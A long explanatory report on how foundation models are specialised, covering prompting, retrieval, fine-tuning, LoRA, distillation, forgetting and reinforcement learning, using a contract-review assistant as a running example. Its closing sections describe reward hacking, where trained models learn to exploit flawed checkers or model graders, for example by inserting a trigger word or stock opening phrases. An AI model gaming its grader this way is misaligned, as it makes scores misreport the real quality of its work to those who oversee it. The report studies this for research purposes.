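# Specialising foundation models: how it works, and whether the gains will continue, accelerate or stall

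## What does it mean to specialise a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text from across the internet, and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Specialising it means using it to build a system for one field or task, such as reviewing contracts or predicting how a new composite material will fail. Companies do this in the hope that the system will do that job better or more cheaply than a general model. People disagree about how long specialising will keep producing these gains, and much of the evidence comes from the firms that built the systems and sell them.

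The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The group chose the name because such a model is central but incomplete, a base for other systems rather than a finished product. They also warned that every adapted system inherits the defects of the model underneath. The category is imprecise because it depends on what counts as broad training data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, suggests counting data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a general crawl of the web but exclude a collection of weather records.

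A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given date. In this report, a base model is the model someone starts from when building a specialised system, though some writers use the term only for a model that has had only its initial training.

### Parameters and pretraining

A foundation model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The results depend on its parameters, also called weights, which *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (OECD, 2026) describes as the numbers a model uses to encode everything it learns from data. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them automatically.

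The first and largest stage is pretraining. For a language model, this consists mostly of predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). Suppose the text reads "This Agreement shall be governed by the laws of" and the next word is "England". An untrained model might give "England" a probability of 1 in 50,000. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 10.8. The training program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the penalty, and shifts each one slightly that way. If the probability later reaches 0.3, the penalty falls to about 1.2. Because the correct next word is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and the process can run over trillions of words.

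A foundation model is trained on the narrow task of predicting text, but that text covers many subjects. To predict contracts well, the model's parameters have to capture grammar, legal phrasing and which clauses tend to go together. To predict other pages, they have to capture some arithmetic, some chemistry and a lot of computer code. Someone who then wants a model that specialises in contracts can start from one that already has most of the necessary ability.

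Adapting an existing model can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pretraining alone occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It also cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which means training it further on a smaller, targeted set of examples. The two figures describe different systems, and the smaller one excludes pretraining, but the gap is still very large.

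Fine-tuning a general pretrained model is cheap partly because somebody else has paid for the pretraining, though the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* notes that computing bills can still be significant. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared this usual approach with mixing the specialist material into pretraining from the start. Mixing it in early consistently did better across three domains, ranging from symbolic music to mathematical proofs, even when the material made up only 1–5% of the pretraining mix. The benefit was largest for fields that look least like ordinary web text. Contracts are plentiful online, so leaving specialist material until fine-tuning probably harms a legal assistant less than a music model.

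Not everyone can change a model's parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further. Customers of a closed model send in text and get text back, and can change the parameters only if the developer sells that as a service. Open-weight models have tended to be weaker. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on clause-level contract review and found closed ones ahead overall, though the best open ones were closing the gap. A firm that trains its own specialist therefore often starts with a weaker model.

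### Four places to specialise

Suppose a manufacturer's legal department wants an assistant that reads supplier contracts and flags each clause that breaks company policy. One such clause renews the contract automatically unless the company gives 90 days' notice. Another caps the supplier's liability below the contract's value.

The easiest way to start specialising a model is with the prompt, the text it receives with each request. The lawyers write out the policy, add an example of a bad renewal clause and ask for the answer in a fixed format. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so without the instructions the assistant is a general model again. In *LLMs for LLMs*, Klem (2025) used this approach with an open-weight model and a public collection of 510 contracts, with more than 13,000 annotations by trained reviewers. Klem avoided training on the grounds that fine-tuning typically needs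 hundreds of thousands of examples or more. That looks too pessimistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

Prompts can still do a good deal. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a set of banking tasks, because different models can fail in different ways on the same prompt. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure excludes developers' time. The method also needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a legal department may lack until a contract goes to court.

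The model can also look up documents. The company's old contracts won't all fit in a prompt, so a search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the clause under review and adds only those. The assistant can then compare the 90-day notice period with the ones the company accepted last year. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system like this for revising clauses. In its tests, general-purpose search models clearly beat those made for legal text, mainly because the legal models could take in only short passages.

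Tools are functions in other software that the model can call. The contract assistant might use a date calculator to find the last day for giving notice, and query the purchasing database for the contract's value, which it needs to judge the liability cap. The harness is the software that passes calls and results between the model and the tools.

Finally, the department can change the model's parameters by training it on thousands of clauses, each labelled with the correct flag. The department then no longer has to include the policy in every request, though it may have to train the model again if the policy changes. Training can also have side effects. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters, the information company, began with relatively simple fine-tuning, which improved the model's performance on the targeted tasks but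 made its other abilities worse.

Lorica also describes a case that compares several of these places. C3 AI, a business-software company, uses an in-house programming system that does not appear in public training data. With document lookup alone, the pass rate on its internal coding test was 11%. Frontier models with agents and tools reached around 60%, but took roughly two minutes per response. C3 AI published these numbers to explain why it trains its own models, so it had little reason to present the alternatives favourably.

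### Three kinds of gain

Any claim of improvement needs a held-out test, a set of examples that the developers keep out of training. Otherwise a high score may reflect memorisation. The legal department would set aside a hundred contracts at the start and use them only for scoring. Public tests are harder to keep out of training, because pretraining data covers so much of the web that it may already include the questions.

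Even on a given test, "better" can mean that the system outperforms its own base model, outperforms the best frontier model, or costs less at equal quality. The figures below are invented.

| System | Policy breaches flagged correctly | Running cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | 60% | $0.02 |
| The same model after training on contracts | 80% | $0.03 |
| Mid-priced general model | 80% | $0.12 |
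| Best frontier model | 85% | $0.30 |

The trained assistant scores 20 points higher than its base model and 5 points lower than the best frontier model. Both comparisons are accurate, so a vendor could advertise the first and a rival the second. The assistant costs a quarter as much to run as the mid-priced model, which matches it in quality, but the buyer must also recover the cost of training. If training cost $18,000, a saving of $0.09 per contract would cover it after 200,000 contracts. A large document-processing firm could reach that volume, but it is far too high for a manufacturer that signs 5,000 contracts a year.

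Suppose the department instead leaves the frontier model's parameters unchanged and gives it instructions, documents and tools, and the model then reaches 90% at $0.45. The base model is also the best frontier model in this case, so the first two gains are the same 5 points, and the running cost has risen.

In real results, too, a specialised model can improve on its base without clearly beating the best general model. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 problems from current materials research and adapted an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to the field. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%. The best general model, GPT-6-Astra, scored 53.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9 to 58.4, so the adapted model gained 18.7 points over its base but had no detectable lead over GPT-6-Astra. The team also used the benchmark to guide the adaptation, so it may not have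 been fully held out, although scores rose on public materials tests as well.

A specialised model may not even outperform its base. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a model fine-tuned for medicine, with its general counterpart from the Llama-3.1-8B family. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

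Specialised models can clearly beat frontier models on narrow tasks. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), small tuned models scored 0.88 at labelling how two things named in a sentence are related, against 0.70 for frontier models. The frontier models were given no worked examples, which matters when a test has its own labelling conventions. A specialised model from 2019 had already scored 0.89.

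Which frontier model is best depends on the task. The survey *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found no single leader that year, so a specialised system that beats one famous general model may not have beaten the best general model for its task.

Olava Extract, from the legal-software firm Onit, is a real counterpart to the contract assistant. It extracts 26 kinds of information from contracts, such as renewal terms and liability limits. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), Onit's own study, tested it on 24 held-out contracts. The study reports F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of extracted answers that are right) and R is recall (the share of right answers that the model extracts). Olava Extract scored 0.842 and the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.820. The result is best read as a tie, because the study used a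 single run on so few contracts and gave no confidence intervals.

The cost result is stronger. Olava Extract cost $0.018 per contract, compared with $0.187 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the natural comparison at equal quality. But the low figure depends on processing contracts in a batch. Processing them one at a time cost $0.147 per contract, which removes most of the advantage. These figures also cover only running the model. The study gives no score for the base model, so readers cannot tell how much the training contributed.

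Specialising a model can make it cheaper to run without improving anything else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) could not detect a difference in accuracy between a Qwen model and versions fine-tuned to reason in Greek, because random variation between training runs was too large. But the base model used 1,352 words per correct answer, while the versions trained only on reasoning used 268 to 294. The gap narrows or even reverses for some model families when counted in tokens, the unit providers usually bill by.

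### Continue, accelerate or stall

Gains from specialisation *continue* if each new round adds about as much as the last for similar effort. They *accelerate* if the effort falls or the gain grows. They *stall* if further effort adds little, or if general models come to perform as well as specialised ones.

Suppose a team spends $100,000 on its contract assistant and gains 6 points on the held-out test. The gains would be continuing if the next $100,000 added another 6 points, accelerating if it added 12 or if 6 points took only $20,000, and stalling if it added half a point. They can also stall because general models improve. Suppose the assistant scores 90% and the best frontier model 85%, and then a new general model scores 91% with a short prompt. The team can rebuild on the new model, and will regain its advantage if the same work improves that model too. Otherwise, the new model can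 already do what the specialisation used to add.

The answer can differ between the three gains, because a specialist may lose its lead in quality but stay far cheaper for years. The choice of test matters too, because scores near the maximum leave little room for improvement. On an older materials exam, the two versions of Qwen that Chen and colleagues compared scored 94.8% and 94.9%, so anyone using only that exam would have concluded that adaptation had no effect.

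These outcomes are also separate from forecasts about AI as a whole. The OECD sets out four scenarios for 2030, in which general progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Fast general progress could make specialisation stall if each new frontier model can already do what specialised models are built to do.

Much of the disagreement about effort concerns two inputs. One is human-made data, meaning the examples, corrections and grading criteria that experts produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training (all training after pretraining) "highly labour-intensive", and adds that synthetic data, which programs or models generate, is reducing the labour. At Onit, a frontier model wrote the training labels, and lawyers labelled the test contracts. In one scenario in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a shortage of good datasets for specialised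 work helps slow progress after 2028.

The other input is custom tools. The same scenarios allow for further gains from integrating AI systems into products even if the models improve slowly. People disagree about whether each field will keep needing its own connections, built and maintained by hand, or whether general models will manage with the software people already use at work.

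## How does training on examples turn a general model into a specialist?

Training the contract assistant on clauses that lawyers have labelled is an example of supervised fine-tuning, the most common way to change a model's parameters for a particular job. The training program adjusts the model until its answers resemble the lawyers'.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Each example has an input, x, and a demonstration, y. Here x is the instruction plus a clause, and y is the correct flag. The program runs the model on both and reads off the probability it gives to each token of the demonstration, given the input and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The loss adds up the penalties:

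L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and t counts through the tokens of the demonstration. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, except that it usually covers only the answer. Suppose the correct flag is three tokens long and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The penalties are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 2.41.

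As in pretraining, the program then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If the three probabilities later reach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the loss has fallen to 0.38. In practice the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step and goes through the whole training set a few times.

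This procedure only makes the lawyers' answers more probable, without explaining to the model why a clause breaks company policy. But every clause passes through the same parameters, so the change carries over to clauses that weren't among the examples. Biases in the examples carry over too. If most of the training clauses were breaches, the assistant may start to flag acceptable clauses as breaches.

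Something like this may have happened to UltraMedical, the medical model that did worse than its general counterpart in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. On 1,495 questions about what a medical term means, UltraMedical scored 74.1% and the general model 76.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap was clearer on 2,990 yes-or-no questions about whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, where UltraMedical scored 53.1%, the general model scored 58.8%, and guessing would give 50%. In 367 of the 368 questions that only UltraMedical got wrong, it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet", as jargon.

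The study also traced the answers to largely the same internal components in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to those that favoured the answer "jargon". Adjusting the weights recovered 3 points, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there and that training had shifted the threshold. However, the study compared only one pair of models, and it doesn't separate the effect of medical fine-tuning from that of the developers' other training choices for UltraMedical.

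### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining needs only text from the field, whereas fine-tuning needs a person or another model to supply the answers. The model goes back to predicting the next token, now across medical articles or court judgments, and training counts the loss on every token. This is meant to help the model absorb the field's vocabulary and facts. Fine-tuning sets typically hold thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, but continued pretraining often uses billions of words. A manufacturer that signs 5,000 contracts a year, at 10,000 words each, produces only 50 million words.

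Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, used about a hundred times as much data to build German medical models. Hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside service, so the team wanted small models that could run on site. They had a general model label about 260,000 web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over 428 million German pages. That left 7.3 million pages, totalling 5.1 billion words. The team then trained three models on this text, going through it twice.

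The training damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. To repair it, the team merged each new model with its original by calculating parameters somewhere between those of the two models, which needs no further training. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical tests.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
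| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

7B and 24B are parameter counts in billions. Specialisation closed about half the gap between the small Qwen model and the general 24B model. The 24B model gained much less, and its improvement could be partly noise because the standard errors are about 1.5 points.

The specialised models did less well on written answers than on tests. Another AI model compared answers in pairs, and the small Qwen model's win rate against the general 24B model rose from 9% to 31% after specialisation. Doll and colleagues call the specialised model competitive, but it still lost most of the time. The specialised 24B model lost to the general version, despite its better test scores. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12, although the Qwen model didn't have this problem. No doctors judged the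 answers, and the questions were machine translations, so I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and the hardware must hold several extra numbers for each one during training. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), this usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the need for most of that extra hardware.

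Most of a model's parameters sit in weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 64, A is 64 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 64, so together they have 2 × 64 × 4,096 = 524,288 parameters, about 3% of the original. A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 64 and B expands those back to 4,096, so the correction can depend on only 64 combinations of the input. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Most versions multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.

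LoRA reduces arithmetic by less than it reduces trained parameters, because the data still has to pass through the full matrix. For a matrix with N rows and columns and an update of rank R, full training takes about 3N² multiplications per token and LoRA about 2N² + 6NR. In the example above, LoRA needs 70% as many multiplications as full training. A company can also store many of these small updates, called adapters, and serve them all from one copy of the base model.

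Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. To do so, LoRA had to cover all the layers, including the large ones that hold most of the parameters, and needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

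The company's rules of thumb give a rough idea of where that happens. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on an 8B Llama model has 0.7 billion parameters, so it could hold around 1.4 billion bits. Memorising ten thousand contract examples of 500 tokens each would take about 5 million bits, which fits easily. The German medical text would take more than 5 billion, which is more than the adapter could hold. These figures overstate what an adapter needs, because useful learning doesn't require memorising every token, but they suggest that LoRA suits the legal department better than the German hospitals.

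Other results are less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a shortfall of 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples when both methods follow the same procedure. It also cites work on a 7B Llama model in which ranks 16 and 64 trailed full training, while rank 256 matched it on instruction-following but not on continued pretraining. Thinking Machines compared losses rather than task scores, which may explain some of the disagreement.

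### Distillation

The demonstrations can also come from another model. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger or already trained for the field. The simplest version is ordinary fine-tuning on text the teacher generated. Onit did something close to this when it used a frontier model to label its training contracts.

One weakness of imitating finished answers is a mismatch between training and use, according to *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026). During training, the student always continues text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. If the contract assistant misreads a notice period in its first sentence, it may never have seen an example of how to recover.

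On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token at that point. A common version minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

E[Σₜ log(p_student(yₜ) / p_teacher(yₜ))]

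The average, E, is taken over answers that the student writes. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06. The ratio is 10, so the penalty is 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token. If the teacher gives it 0.8 instead, the penalty is −0.29 and the token becomes more likely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the most common version scores only the tokens the student chose, which reduces the computation needed.

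The student therefore gets feedback on every token, instead of a single mark for whether the whole answer was right. But the teacher can grade only what the student tries. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this objective puts little direct pressure on the student to adopt good approaches it never explores. If the contract assistant never checks a liability cap against the contract's value, grading its attempts may not teach it to.

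In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information, such as the correct answer (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). A model is often better at judging an attempt when it has the answer than at writing one without it. This method helps when no stronger teacher is available, but someone still has to supply the extra information.

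### Adding specialist data earlier

All these methods start from a finished general model, whereas *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found an advantage in adding specialist text during pretraining. The team at DatologyAI, a data-curation company, pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, they replaced up to 5% of this text with specialist text, repeating the same 300 million tokens about 33 times at the 5% level. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialist text until the loss on held-out text stopped improving.

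Early mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The usual approach needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same loss. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music test. For proofs, the 1B model with early mixing beat a 3B model that saw specialist text only in fine-tuning. Early mixing probably helps because the general text surrounding the specialist examples makes the model slower to memorise them.

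With a small collection of 30 million tokens, adding the specialist text in the last tenth of pretraining worked better, but with 3 million even that caused too much memorisation. The cost is also hard to recover. DatologyAI estimates that the 1B model becomes cheaper overall than the fine-tuned 3B model only after processing about 1 trillion tokens. At 20,000 tokens per contract, that is 50 million contracts, or 10,000 years' worth for the manufacturer.

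A developer building many specialists can share much of the training among them. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied how much training the specialists should have in common. They sorted web text into 16 groups by topic, trained one model on all of it, made 16 copies, and continued training each copy on one group. If the shared stage uses D tokens and each copy then trains on D′ more, the total is D + 16D′ tokens.

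A token of shared training benefits all 16 models, while a token of specialised training benefits one. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only once a specialised token lowers the loss in its own field 16 times as much as a shared token does. The best point to split can come even later if many training tokens remain. The team fitted an equation to the results of hundreds of training runs to predict when to split. For 1.3B models with 720 billion training tokens in total, they used 340 billion for shared training, leaving about 24 billion for each specialist.

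The specialists had 9.33% lower perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) than a single model trained with the whole budget, averaged over five specialist collections. The largest gains were on legal opinions and scientific papers. On general question-answering tests, the improvement was 1.5–2%. To get the full benefit, the developer has to keep all 16 models available and send each question to the right one. Seto and colleagues tested no specialist larger than 2.7B parameters, so the best split for a frontier model is unknown.

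### Why models forget

Thomson Reuters found that fine-tuning made its model worse at other tasks. This is called forgetting, and it happens because old and new abilities depend on the same parameters. When a model is trained on contract clauses, the loss doesn't penalise it for getting worse at arithmetic, so training can overwrite abilities it doesn't need for the clauses.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one trained on 17,000 had little spare capacity and lost some English with any gain in Spanish. Developers often train small commercial models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, in some cases on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. If the result holds at larger sizes, the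 cheapest base models may also tolerate the fewest rounds of specialisation.

Speed matters as well. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in these experiments, but halving it roughly doubled the number of steps. Mixing some of the old training data into the new, known as replay, allowed the team to train quickly with little forgetting. The training then minimises

L_total = L_new + λL_replay

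where λ sets how strongly to protect the old behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy but adds that developers rarely publish their pretraining data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. Nemotron 3 Super's developer had published its post-training data, so the Jupiter-N team could mix some of it with new answers from the unmodified model.

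Marek and colleagues found that a model can generate its own replay data. They gave a 1B Llama model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract and the start of a computer program. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. Penalising any change in its predictions on the self-generated text almost eliminated forgetting on science and general-knowledge tests. Simply training on another developer's pretraining text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model had to learn that text too.

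LoRA is a less certain remedy. Earlier work found that it learns less but forgets less, which makes sense for a small update. In one test by Marek and colleagues, however, it learned less and forgot more. That test used the same low learning rate for every method, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher, so LoRA may have been at a disadvantage.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

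In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Several studies have found that this damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

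Their explanation is that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Suppose a clause has two equally good answers. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.1, and gets the clause wrong the rest of the time. Rewarding correct answers can raise these to about 0.86 and 0.14, keeping their proportions. If the lawyers' demonstrations all use the second answer, fine-tuning pushes its probability towards 1. Both trained models are then always right, but the fine-tuned one has moved much further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.3 compared with 0.36.

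That distance, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The amount by which the parameters changed predicted forgetting much less well. For the image task, the team also built demonstrations that were correct and as close as possible to what the base model already did. Supervised fine-tuning on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains the model on, which are close to those the model already gives.

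*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose habits were presumably closer to the large model's. On one difficult science test outside the training material, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

The size of reinforcement learning's advantage is now in dispute. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a low learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but left the model short of its target score. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) retested that paper's strongest case, an 8B Llama model learning a general-knowledge test. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task, and the model lost essentially none of its old abilities.

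Joshi and colleagues found much the same for tool use with a 7B Qwen model. Reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A team that chose its settings by the new score alone would have given up a good deal of general ability for one more correct answer. The small test is also a weakness, because they used the same 97 questions to choose the settings and to report the result.

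Poor settings probably explain part of the reported gap, but perhaps not all of it. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method, and reinforcement learning still did better on their smaller model. Nobody in this dispute has tested a frontier model. The practical difference may be modest for the legal department. It can fine-tune gently on its lawyers' examples, test the model's general abilities as well as its contract work, and choose the version that does well on both.

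## How does reinforcement learning train a specialist?

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply the right answer, which works for flagging a clause because the answer is short. But suppose the legal department also wants its assistant to read everything on file about a supplier and draft a memo on what to renegotiate. A good memo could take many forms. Writing one might take a lawyer a day, while judging someone else's might take her half an hour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the memos itself, and the department supplies only the tasks and a way to score the results.

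### Attempt, grade, update

A training task is packaged as an environment, which includes the task's files, tools and grading method. For the memo, that might mean a one-paragraph request, twenty contracts and emails, a search tool and a list of points to cover. The model attempts the task several times. Each complete attempt, from the first search to the finished memo, is called a rollout, and rollouts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A grader scores the rollouts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely, then moves on to new tasks.

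A score of 0.7 means little by itself, since it could be excellent on a difficult file and poor on an easy one. An older method trains a second model to estimate what score to expect, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model by comparing each rollout with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

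Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four draft memos score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training reinforces the first two memos and discourages the other two. It reinforces the best memo three times as strongly as the second-best.

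Leaving out some safeguards, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | x, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; θ)

This is the fine-tuning loss, except that the model wrote the text and each rollout has a weight, which can be negative and is the same for every token in the rollout. If the best memo involved ten pointless searches, training makes those searches more likely too, and it takes comparisons across many groups to get rid of them.

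If all four memos get the same score, such as 0.6, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often when grading is pass or fail. With eight rollouts and a 50% chance of passing, 99% of groups contain both passes and failures. With a 5% chance, 34% do, and with a 1% chance, only 8% do. Mixed groups are also rare when the model nearly always passes. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards groups with identical scores and samples more tasks until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on tasks of medium difficulty and leaves the hard ones unlearned. In either case, the base model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often.

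Near-ties cause a different problem. If the scores are 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the standard deviation is only 0.007, so the top memo gets an advantage of 1.41. That is slightly more than the memo scoring 0.9 got in the first group, even though the top memo's lead here is only 0.01 and may just come from inconsistent grading.

### When a program does the grading

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the answer key. These rewards are cheap and need no human marking once the key exists. For example, a program could score the contract assistant on whether it calculates the correct last day for giving notice.

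The checking programs make mistakes, though. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of this problem in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, because a program that matches text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the answer key. Software tests tend to accept wrong solutions, because they check only some of what a program should do. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, an automated attacker succeeded 28.5% of the time in finding a wrong solution that passed.

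A simple calculation shows how much such errors matter when they occur at random. If the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, correct answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

With a at 10% and b at 20%, J is 0.7, so the training signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of questions, and a 7B Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the scores were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed.

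Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In another experiment, a planted flaw made the checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of its arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no flaw. Once a few rollouts contain the word and score well, the advantage formula rewards them like any other success. Training that raises the score without improving the work is called reward hacking, or reward gaming. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find and repeat the error.

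### When a model grades against a rubric

No program can check whether a memo gives sensible advice. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria, with another AI model deciding which ones the work meets. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

A rubric for the memo might give 3 points for identifying the automatic renewal, 2 for comparing the liability cap with the contract's value and 1 for stating the last day for giving notice. A memo that misses only the liability cap scores 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open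 ones worked better than using either alone.

Rubrics also solve part of the equal-scores problem. If no rollout produces a perfect memo, a pass-or-fail grader gives them all zero, but a rubric with 50 criteria can still score the better attempts higher.

However, a model grader is easier to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model graders judged a fixed set of mathematics answers more accurately than rule-based checkers did, but were more vulnerable once a model was training against them. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey gave credit for stock opening phrases, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it were just "Thought Process:".

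### Learning to please the grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways rubric-based training can go wrong. The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

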